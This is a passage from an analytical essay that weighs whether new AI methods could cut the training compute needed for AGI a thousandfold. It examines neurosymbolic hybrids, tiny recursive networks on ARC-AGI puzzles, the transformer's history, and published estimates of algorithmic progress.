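The calculation is rough because π0's failures were concentrated early in the game, but it fits Duggan and colleagues' finding that π0 failed mainly because it couldn't place the gripper accurately. With four blocks, which π0 had never trained on, it also seemed to repeat the movements for three, and giving it the right moves didn't help. So the planner alone doesn't explain the hybrid's success. The hybrid's small networks also had a simpler task, because the symbolic part gave them only the positions of the relevant blocks, measured from the gripper. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* quotes the team's Matthias Scheutz, who credits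 rules that reduce trial and error in learning, but both systems in this study learned by imitation.

People gave the system more knowledge than π0 received, but they did not write down the rules of the puzzle. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a person demonstrates and labels each skill, and compares photographs to identify which ones show the same arrangement. This produces a map of which moves lead from one arrangement to another, and a solver looks for the simplest set of rules that would produce that map. The method assumes that the map is complete and free of errors. Such a map is fairly easy to make for the Towers of Hanoi, because three blocks have only 27 legal arrangements and the rules never change.

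### What Chollet and Marcus say about compute

Chollet's case is mainly about learning from few examples. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes between judging things by overall similarity, as when someone recognizes a kind of beetle, and finding exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two functions could share code. He thinks deep learning handles only similarity well. Structural matching can work from as few as two examples, and he wants to automate it with program search guided by neural networks. Useful parts of each program would go into a shared library, so that no system had to solve the same problem twice. In 2025, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded a company called Ndea to develop this kind of search.

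He calls program search tremendously inefficient and says it can produce only very short programs, which is why he wants networks to guide it. He defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, measured by the range of new situations a system can handle relative to its experience and built-in knowledge, not relative to its compute. But he objects to OpenAI's o3 costing thousands of dollars per ARC-AGI puzzle, because he thinks intelligence should use as few resources as possible. That is a standard for future systems, and he doesn't estimate how much compute training one would take.

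Chollet's claims about reliability are much firmer. He says that LLMs fail on problems unlike those in their training data, even simple ones, and that making the models larger hasn't helped. Some of his evidence is now out of date, since LLMs that reason at length have nearly solved the first ARC-AGI test. He could answer that these systems search for a solution while they work, which is part of what he recommends.

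Marcus makes his case in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which is about the Tufts study. He treats the hybrid's success with a fourth block and its low energy use as separate results. He says π0 shows the same weakness that Apple researchers had found in LLMs, which solved small versions of the Towers of Hanoi but failed on larger ones. The single-move figures suggest he is only partly right. He also argues that LLMs use compute efficiently to recognize patterns when the results needn't be perfect, but inefficiently to plan.

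Marcus cautions that the Tufts system serves a single purpose, that nobody yet has a general one, and that hybrids are only a starting point. He also says he would rather see a trillion dollars go into hybrids and other new approaches than into more LLMs, so he evidently doesn't expect the research to be cheap.

### Tasks without a checker

The savings in geometry and the Towers of Hanoi depend on having a formal language for the problem and a way to check the answer. The original AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66 per cent of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its successor's could express 88 per cent. The problems it still can't express involve inequalities, solid figures or a variable number of points. Translating problems into the formal language was also difficult. Gemini correctly translated 33 of 44 problems for Chervonyi and colleagues. When Duan and colleagues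 used GPT-4o, it automatically translated fewer than 20 per cent of problems into a form that passed a numerical check. Newer models would probably do better, but the system would then depend on an LLM and the compute used to train it.

Most work has no formal language, so no program can check whether a legal argument will persuade a judge or whether a business plan is sound. A fallible checker helps much less than a perfect one. Suppose again that one answer in 100 is right, and that the checker wrongly accepts one wrong answer in 100. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts the 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

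Defenders of program search can fairly reply that it needs only examples of inputs and correct outputs, not a formal statement of the task. They can also fairly say that software, circuit design and much of mathematics have good ways to check results, and that these fields are valuable enough to justify the approach. But AGI as Byrnes defines it must be able to found and run a company, and most of that work has neither a checker nor a supply of correct outputs.

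### Knowledge built in by people

Duan and colleagues needed no training compute partly because they and generations of earlier geometers supplied the knowledge. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, training AlphaGeometry's network would cost about $5,000. Generating its theorems would cost about $144,000 if a CPU worker-hour costs two cents. The total would pay a specialist $50 an hour for about 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Hand-written rules of thumb therefore save money if specialists can write them in less time than that, as they evidently can in geometry.

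The work must be redone for each new field. Trinh and colleagues say that another branch of mathematics would need its own formal definitions, a generator of random problems, a symbolic engine and a way to trace each conclusion back to its premises. They expect difficulties with each, and note that the formal treatment of combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, is still very immature. The computer scientist Richard Sutton warns against this kind of effort in his "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with more compute eventually overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge.

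Proponents answer that people need to write a rule only once, after which every copy of the system can use it without further work, and that machines can increasingly learn the rules themselves. Lorang and colleagues' solver is an example, and it learned some of its skills from only five demonstrations. Their method still needs a complete and error-free map of the possible moves, which would be hard to get in a real kitchen, where people move things between photographs.

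### LLMs that write and run code

Programming assistants built on LLMs already combine a network with symbolic tools. The LLM writes a program, the computer runs it, and the LLM uses any error messages to correct it. This loop resembles AlphaGeometry's, but the network is far larger.

An LLM can save a lot of inference compute by writing code and running it. If Llama 3.1-405B wrote a 500-token sorting program, it would use 4e14 FLOP, and the program could then sort a million lists of 100 numbers with very little further compute. If Llama sorted those lists itself, at 200 tokens each, it would use 1.6e20 FLOP, or 400,000 times as much. But both approaches require a trained LLM, and training Llama took 3.8e25 FLOP. Reliable checks on a model's output can even increase total compute, because they make it worthwhile to generate more attempts.

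DeepMind's geometry work also moved from a network of 151 million parameters to several based on Gemini. Chervonyi and colleagues found that their language models could also write complete proofs without the symbolic engine. At the time, OpenAI's o1 solved none of the 50 problems on its own. In July 2025, a version of Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the IMO, working entirely in ordinary language.

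Marcus's side can reply that developers use huge networks because they already have them, and that hybrids can work with much smaller ones. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) supports this for simulated household tasks. A network looks for the few relevant facts, such as where a cup is, and a planning program works out the steps. Success rates were between 90 and 99.5 per cent for every network size tested, and small networks with the planner were more reliable than much larger ones without it.

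In these simulated homes, though, the planner has a fixed list of actions with known effects, so the network only has to recognize what is there. For open-ended work, the network would also have to generate ideas to try. Random suggestions were nearly good enough in geometry because the engine could test thousands per problem. Someone starting a company can test only a few ideas a year, so most would have to be good. Large LLMs are currently the only networks that generate good ideas across many fields.

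## Very small networks that reason in repeated steps

When an LLM works on a hard problem, it writes out its reasoning as text, and every token takes another pass through a very large network. Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of step-by-step reasoning from a tiny network that repeatedly updates its internal state and outputs only the answer. They have tested these networks on the same puzzles as LLMs, which allows a more direct comparison than work on robots or geometry does.

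### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles use grids of coloured cells, up to 30 by 30. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every cell must be right. In one puzzle, a grey column divides the input into two panels, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both. Puzzles like this require hardly any factual knowledge, which suits a small network.

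ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 and the much harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Developers usually report their own scores on public puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, checks selected claims on a "semi-private" set that it keeps offline (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*).

### Depth from repetition

A network's depth is the number of layers its input passes through. Deeper networks can carry out longer chains of calculation, but each extra layer normally adds parameters. A recursive network avoids adding parameters by sending its output back through the same few layers.

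*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the simplest version, Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM keeps three blocks of numbers: the puzzle, its current answer and working notes. It updates the notes six times using all three blocks, then updates the answer once using the old answer and the notes. A round is three of these cycles, or 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers. TRM runs 16 rounds on a test puzzle, for a total depth of 672 layers. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it already has.

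Repetition saves parameters, but each repeat still costs compute:

FLOP per puzzle = 2 × N × k × cells × variants

Here N is the number of parameters and k is the number of times the network runs, 21 per round and 336 in total. The largest grid has 900 cells. TRM also solves about 1,000 variants of each puzzle, made by rotating, reflecting, shifting or recolouring the grids, and submits the most common answers. Solving one puzzle this way takes about 4e15 FLOP, as much as Llama 3.1-405B uses to write 5,000 tokens, although Llama has 58,000 times as many parameters.

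### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM is a simplified version of an earlier system from the Singapore start-up Sapient Intelligence. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes that system, a network of 27 million parameters with two modules. A fast module works on details, and a slow one updates the overall plan after the fast one has taken several steps. The design imitates the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. After training, the slow module's activity varied in about three times as many dimensions as the fast module's. The developers compare this with a ratio of 2.25 between areas of the mouse cortex, but acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

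The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. It also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, of which the LLMs solved none. The Sudoku result is weak evidence of general reasoning, because the ordinary solving program that the developers used to grade the puzzles needs no training and makes only 22 wrong guesses per puzzle on average.

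When ARC Prize tested HRM on the semi-private puzzles, it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time to find out which parts mattered.

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
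| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | About doubled |
| Training only on the puzzles used in the test | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed little. Even the small difference from the transformer may be because HRM used more compute. Most of the gain came from refining answers repeatedly, especially during training, and from practising on many variants of each puzzle. Konstantin Schürholt of Ndea, Chollet's program-search company, led the analysis. Ndea favours its own approach, but ARC Prize published the code so that others can check the results.

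The fourth row of the table shows an important limit of HRM, which can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle until someone trains it again. HRM trains on the examples from the test puzzles, though not on the final answers. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for that variant of the puzzle, so it must already have learned the rule in training. TRM has the same limit. Its figure of 7 million parameters leaves out the identifiers, which take up 512 numbers for each variant of some 960 puzzles, or about 490 million in total.

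In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a post on a personal blog, a developer who writes as mvakde reports similar performance without any special architecture. An ordinary transformer with 28 million parameters scored 27.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after two hours of training from scratch, at a total cost of about $2. The result is self-reported, but it agrees with what ARC Prize found when it replaced HRM's modules.

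### The Tiny Recursive Model

TRM replaced HRM's two modules with one network a quarter of the size and did better. It scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize trained its own copy, which scored 40 and 6.2 per cent. By Jolicoeur-Martineau's figures, TRM beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37 and 4.9 per cent, but not Grok 4, which scored 66.7 and 16 per cent.

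Training TRM for these puzzles took about three days on four H100s, or at most 6e20 FLOP, which is roughly 1/860,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Few results in AI look more favourable to the claim that much less compute is enough, but Grok 4's training also produced all its other abilities, whereas TRM can only solve the kind of puzzle it trained on. The best design also depends on the puzzle. The version that solved 87.4 per cent of the hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes, while another solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes and 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus.

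TRM also got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged it. When she used four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the compute about the same, the Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent. More repetition stopped helping beyond 42 layers per round. She suspects that larger networks overfit because there are only 1,000 training Sudokus, but says she has no theory of why recursion helps so much. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) add in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that the original results don't separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of extra computation at test time and built-in knowledge of the tasks.

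Later work reduced the amount of retraining. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a network that had trained for over 700,000 steps on 1,280 public puzzles needed only 12,500 more steps to adapt to new ones. It scored 6.67 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while program search guided by an LLM had already reached 29.4 per cent.

Some systems built around commercial LLMs also use repeated refinement. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization's report on that year's competition, includes them in its discussion of refinement, which it calls the defining theme of the year. A small network's success with the technique therefore doesn't show that large models are unnecessary.

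### BDH-CQ

Pathway's BDH-CQ, with 150 million parameters, removes the need to retrain for each puzzle. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe two stages, which in simplified form are:

new memory = U(old memory, next example)

new state = F(old state, final memory)

The network applies U once for each example, which builds up the rule in its memory. It then applies F repeatedly to work on the new grid and converts the final state into an answer. Its parameters stay fixed throughout. The company keeps the exact form of U and F secret.

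BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5 per cent. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. At $3 an hour for the chip, that comes to $0.0007 a puzzle. Pathway (2026) says this is about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2 per cent at $0.008 a puzzle.

ARC Prize does not appear to have verified the result. BDH-CQ is not on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and the rules that ARC Prize applied to HRM require systems like this to be open source. The "independent" auditors who reproduced the score are co-authors of the paper, and they tested the system without access to its parameters. Łukasz Kaiser, who helped invent the transformer, also says he replicated the score, but Pathway lists him among its investors and advisers.

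The comparison with Luna is also uneven, because ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private puzzles. HRM scored nine points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, and a similar drop would leave BDH-CQ at about 20 per cent. The cost is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same 118 puzzles solved. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be three times cheaper than Luna rather than 11 times cheaper.

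BDH-CQ, which was trained on public and private ARC-style puzzles, doesn't always find a general rule. Its developers tested it on new puzzles that required sorting bars by height, after showing it examples with two to four bars. It did well with five bars, but got 8 of 24 answers right with seven and only 1 of 24 with eight. When one of the examples had eight bars, it got 13 of 24. The few lines of code that Chollet has in mind would sort any number of bars.

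### What the lower price buys

The cheapest systems still score far below the best ones. ARC Prize verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, and TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* puts Claude Opus 5 in the same range.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 32% (ARC Prize) | $1.48 | Training and running |
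| TRM | 40% (ARC Prize) | $1.76 | Training and running |
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% (developers, public set) | $0.0007 | Running |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low setting | 34.2% (ARC Prize) | $0.008 | Price to users |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% (ARC Prize) | $0.52 | Price to users |

Gemini costs about 740 times as much per puzzle as BDH-CQ and scores 68.5 points more. Per correct answer, it costs about 220 times as much. Someone who needed answers only to the puzzles that BDH-CQ can solve would save a lot of money by using it. But running BDH-CQ 740 times on each puzzle wouldn't close the gap in scores, because repeated requests gave exactly the same answers.

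BDH-CQ could try each puzzle first and pass its failures to Gemini. Even with a free and perfect way to spot those failures, Gemini would still handle 70.5 per cent of the puzzles. The average cost per puzzle would fall from $0.52 to about $0.37, a saving of 29 per cent. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the puzzles left for Gemini would be the harder ones.

Prices are also a poor measure of compute. Pathway first announced that Luna cost 57 times as much as BDH-CQ, and the figure fell to 11 when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, although neither network had changed. Hardware time is a better guide. An H200 performs perhaps 5e14 FLOP in 0.85 seconds, enough for Llama 3.1-405B to write about 600 tokens. An LLM often writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so BDH-CQ's saving in inference compute is probably real. However, the paper doesn't give BDH-CQ's training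 compute.

### Plans and results at larger scale

Pathway concedes that BDH-CQ is a specialist and its commercial rivals are general-purpose. But it argues that written reasoning is expensive because of the transformer's architecture, and that intelligence doesn't require this expense. On this view, the puzzles are a first demonstration, and the low starting cost leaves room to make the network larger while keeping it cheaper than its rivals. The company plans to try ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 (in which the solver has to explore an unfamiliar interactive environment), mathematics and eventually a language model.

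It has published no scores for these yet. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments show "Transformer-like scaling laws" between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters, but they give no curves or measurements. If the phrase means that error falls with compute at the same rate as for transformers, any advantage in training compute would stay a constant factor instead of growing with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 600-billion-parameter network for one pass through the data would take at least 4.3e25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1-405B took.

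Sapient has also published a language model based on HRM. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained this 1-billion-parameter model for about $1,500, with 1e21 FLOP. They report that it competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much compute. It scored 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

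Most of that saving doesn't come from the recursive design. The developers also trained ordinary transformers with the same compute and added their changes one at a time.

| Model, each trained with the same compute | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict both questions and answers | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Transformer that learns to predict only the answers | 69.8% | 47.7% |
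| The same, reading each question as a whole instead of left to right | 75.1% | 53.2% |
| The same changes, with HRM in place of the transformer | 84.5% | 60.7% |

The best of these transformers nearly matched Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 75.5 per cent on GSM8K and was trained with about 250 times as much compute. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from the training data and from what the network has to predict. Wang and colleagues trained on questions with answers instead of web text. Their largest source was a collection built from existing language-task datasets, which prepare a model well for benchmarks. Some of the other answers came from existing AI models, whose training compute isn't included in the 1e21 FLOP.

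HRM added 9 points on GSM8K and 8 on MMLU with no extra training compute, so recursion seems to help with language as well as puzzles. Nobody has shown how much more compute a network without recursion would need to match those gains, or whether the advantage would persist in larger networks. TRM, which has fewer distinct parts, became unstable in training at 1 billion parameters. HRM-Text was stable at that size, and its developers leave larger versions to future work. Running HRM-Text takes about four times as much compute as running a network of the same size without recursion.

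Wang and colleagues accept that broad knowledge still depends more on model size and data. They suggest combining a small recursive network for reasoning with a separate store of facts it could consult. HRM-Text does not have such a store yet.

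## What past changes of method did to compute requirements

Recursive networks are too new for anyone to know whether they will still save compute at larger scale. The transformer has a longer record. When it was introduced in 2017, it needed less compute than competing methods, and researchers have since estimated how much less.

### The transformer's first results

Before 2017, many of the best translation programs used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward from each word to the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that replaces recurrence with attention, which compares every word in the sentence directly with every other word.

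For a sentence of n words, with d numbers describing each word, a recurrent layer takes about n × d² operations and an attention layer about n² × d. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is 13 million operations for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for the attention layer. The attention layer takes fewer operations only when the text is shorter than 512 words. It can also process all 50 words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, while a recurrent layer has to finish one word before it starts the next.

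The table compares how well the new network and older ones translate from English. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | German: score | German: training FLOP | French: score | French: training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older single network | 26.0 | 2.0e19 | 40.6 | 1.2e20 |
| Best older ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7e19 | 41.3 | 1.2e21 |
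| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3e18 | 38.1 | 3.3e18 |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3e19 | 41.8 | 2.3e19 |

For German, the smaller transformer beat the best older network with a sixth of the compute, and the best ensemble with 1/23. For French, the smaller transformer did worse than the older systems, but the larger one beat the best single network with a fifth of the compute and the best ensemble with 1/52. The comparison with ensembles overstates the transformer's advantage, because training many networks takes a lot of compute to gain the last point or so. The five- or sixfold saving over single networks would be somewhat larger at equal scores, since the transformers also scored higher.

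The new method therefore needed less compute to match the old performance, but this didn't reduce the total that developers used. Even in the 2017 paper, the larger transformer used seven times as much compute as the smaller one to get a better score, and for translation into German it used slightly more than the best older network. Eight years later, xAI trained Grok 4 with over 20 million times as much compute as that larger transformer. Transformers kept improving with size, and developers could spread the training over thousands of chips, so larger training runs became worth paying for.

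### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues from the history of AI that general methods with more compute overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge. In chess, the winning programs relied on deep search rather than human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which favours methods that can use more of it.

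The main criticism of Sutton's argument is that the winning methods also contain a lot of human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in a reply the same month. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, work well partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also designed the transformer's attention layers. Sutton's supporters can answer that these are ideas about how to learn, not facts about the subject, but the distinction is unclear.

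Sutton's bitter lesson doesn't rule out claims that AI will need less compute, though it is sometimes used against all of them. A general learning method that needed a thousandth of the compute would fit it well, provided that the method also improved when given more. The lesson counts more heavily against hand-written rules, such as those that did so well in geometry. It also suggests that developers would use an efficient, general method at the largest scale they could afford, as they did with the transformer.

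### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find which changes were responsible.

In one experiment, researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most changes made little difference. A newer way to represent word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The largest reductions came from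 changing where the network rescales its internal numbers (1.87) and how its parameters are adjusted (1.67).

These savings also don't multiply. If they did, the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

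The explanation they propose is that the gain depends on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each, using the part of the error above an irreducible floor of 1.9:

transformer: error above the floor = 86.2 × C^(-0.093)

LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7 × C^(-0.067)

Here C is training compute. The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. To reduce the error above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5, the transformer needs about 27 times as much compute and the LSTM about 98 times as much. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. This ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

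| Transformer's training compute, FLOP | Compute an LSTM needs for the same error |
|---|---|
| About 1e15 | 7.9 times as much |
| About 3e16 | 29 times as much |
| Typical of leading models in 2017 | about 77 times as much |
| 1.3e22, typical of leading models in 2023 | 352 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the final row compares the LSTM with a transformer trained under an older rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

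The older rule for dividing compute between parameters and data caused the other scale-dependent loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger networks. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 1.3e22 FLOP would train 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens under Chinchilla's. Kaplan's rule needs 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same error at that scale. But with 1e19 FLOP, it needs only about 1 per cent more by the same formulas, so small experiments would hardly have revealed the mistake.

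Changing from LSTMs to transformers (352-fold), correcting the proportions (3.7-fold) and all the other changes (2.6-fold) multiply to a reduction in compute of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale (3.1 of 3.5 orders of magnitude). Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is about 6.5 times higher. Better data or an error in the exponents might explain the difference.

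Such an error could be large. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the experiments at 1e16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also tuned their LSTMs much less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the work considerable weight but objects that it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of compute. A gain might depend on scale over one range of compute but not over another. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

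### How fast methods improve

The 22,000-fold estimate is roughly a threefold gain per year if the gain came steadily from new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why the gain may not have come that way. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018, then only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, Ho and colleagues' method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though nobody had improved them.

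Other estimates are much higher than threefold. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the fall in compute between 2023 and 2025. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

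Few developers disclose enough about their models to fit such lines well. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, a fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Catching up can also depend on another developer's compute. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. This method saves compute for a developer who is catching up, but it doesn't help anyone reach a level of performance for the first time, and there is no teacher model yet for the kind of AGI Byrnes has in mind.

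The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now choose, rewrite and generate text for the tasks they want a model to do well, and pay experts to write more. To test Millidge's claim, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a published body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained networks on the different combinations, with up to 1e19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

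Again, the combined saving was smaller than the product of the two separate savings, which would be 44-fold over the six years. Patel and Han's figure for changing both at once, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold. Their result may also not apply to large models. Small networks have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. And many design improvements make it possible to train large networks at all, for example by keeping the training stable, a benefit that a small experiment wouldn't measure as a saving.

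Byrnes's own breakdown concerns money as well as compute. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Does it reduce FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
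| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

On these figures, the compute needed fell only 40-fold in seven years. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training LLMs, offers the breakdown as a rough check on his views, and many other sets of factors would also multiply to 600. But the breakdown shows how easily a fall in cost can be mistaken for an improvement in algorithms. He suspects that something similar explains the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold improvement a year. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle, and writes software that restores their old efficiency, it may count that software as algorithmic progress. Multiplying this progress by the growth in chips would then count the same gain twice.

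| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in compute for fixed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Byrnes's breakdown, GPT-2 level | 2019–2026 | about 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the growing compute of leading models | 2012–2023 | about 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Scher, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest come from small models, where scale-dependent gains hardly appear, and the highest include gains from imitating larger models. Ho, who later wrote the Epoch AI piece, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Millidge's argument and the scale-dependent gains could both be part of the reason, though Ho isn't sure that the numbers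 fit.

None of these rates shows how much compute a single new method is likely to save. A tenfold yearly improvement that came mostly from better data and larger training runs would be poor evidence that a better learning algorithm could cut compute requirements a thousandfold in one step.

### How much one change has saved

For that, the better guide is a list of individual changes, each measured at a fixed level of performance.

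| Change of method | Saving in training compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | at most about 2-fold | 0.3 |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's, at 1.3e22 FLOP | 3.7-fold | 0.6 |
| Predicting representations instead of pixels (I-JEPA) | about 5-fold | 0.7 |
| Older translation networks to transformers | 5- to 6-fold | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| LSTM to transformer, at the compute of about 2017 | 20- to 77-fold | 1.3 to 1.9 |
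| LSTM to transformer, at 1.3e22 FLOP | 352-fold (extrapolated) | 2.5 |
| Byrnes's claim, compared with GPT-4 | 1,000-fold | 3.0 |
| The same claim, compared with Grok 4 | 25,000-fold | 4.4 |

The range for 2017 comes from three estimates that Gundlach and colleagues report, including their own. They also cite Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That figure covers every improvement over the period, so no single change can have saved nearly that much unless others increased the compute needed.

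A typical successful change has therefore cut compute requirements by less than a factor of 10, and the largest cut them by a factor of between 10 and 100 when it was new. A thousandfold saving would be at least 13 times larger than any of these savings. The table also includes only successes. Most new methods save nothing and go unrecorded, so a method picked at random is much less likely to save compute than the table suggests.

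The list is short, however, and includes only one change of architecture on the scale that Byrnes has in mind. The extrapolated figure for that change is within a factor of three of his claim. If the exponents are off by as much as Gundlach and colleagues allow, and nothing else in their calculation changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers would have cut compute by a factor of between 50 and 3,700 at 1.3e22 FLOP. A thousandfold reduction is unusual but may have a precedent, at least when comparing the new method with an old one that nobody would train at that scale. Reductions have been even greater on narrow tasks, since a few rules of thumb that work only for olympiad geometry made training unnecessary there.

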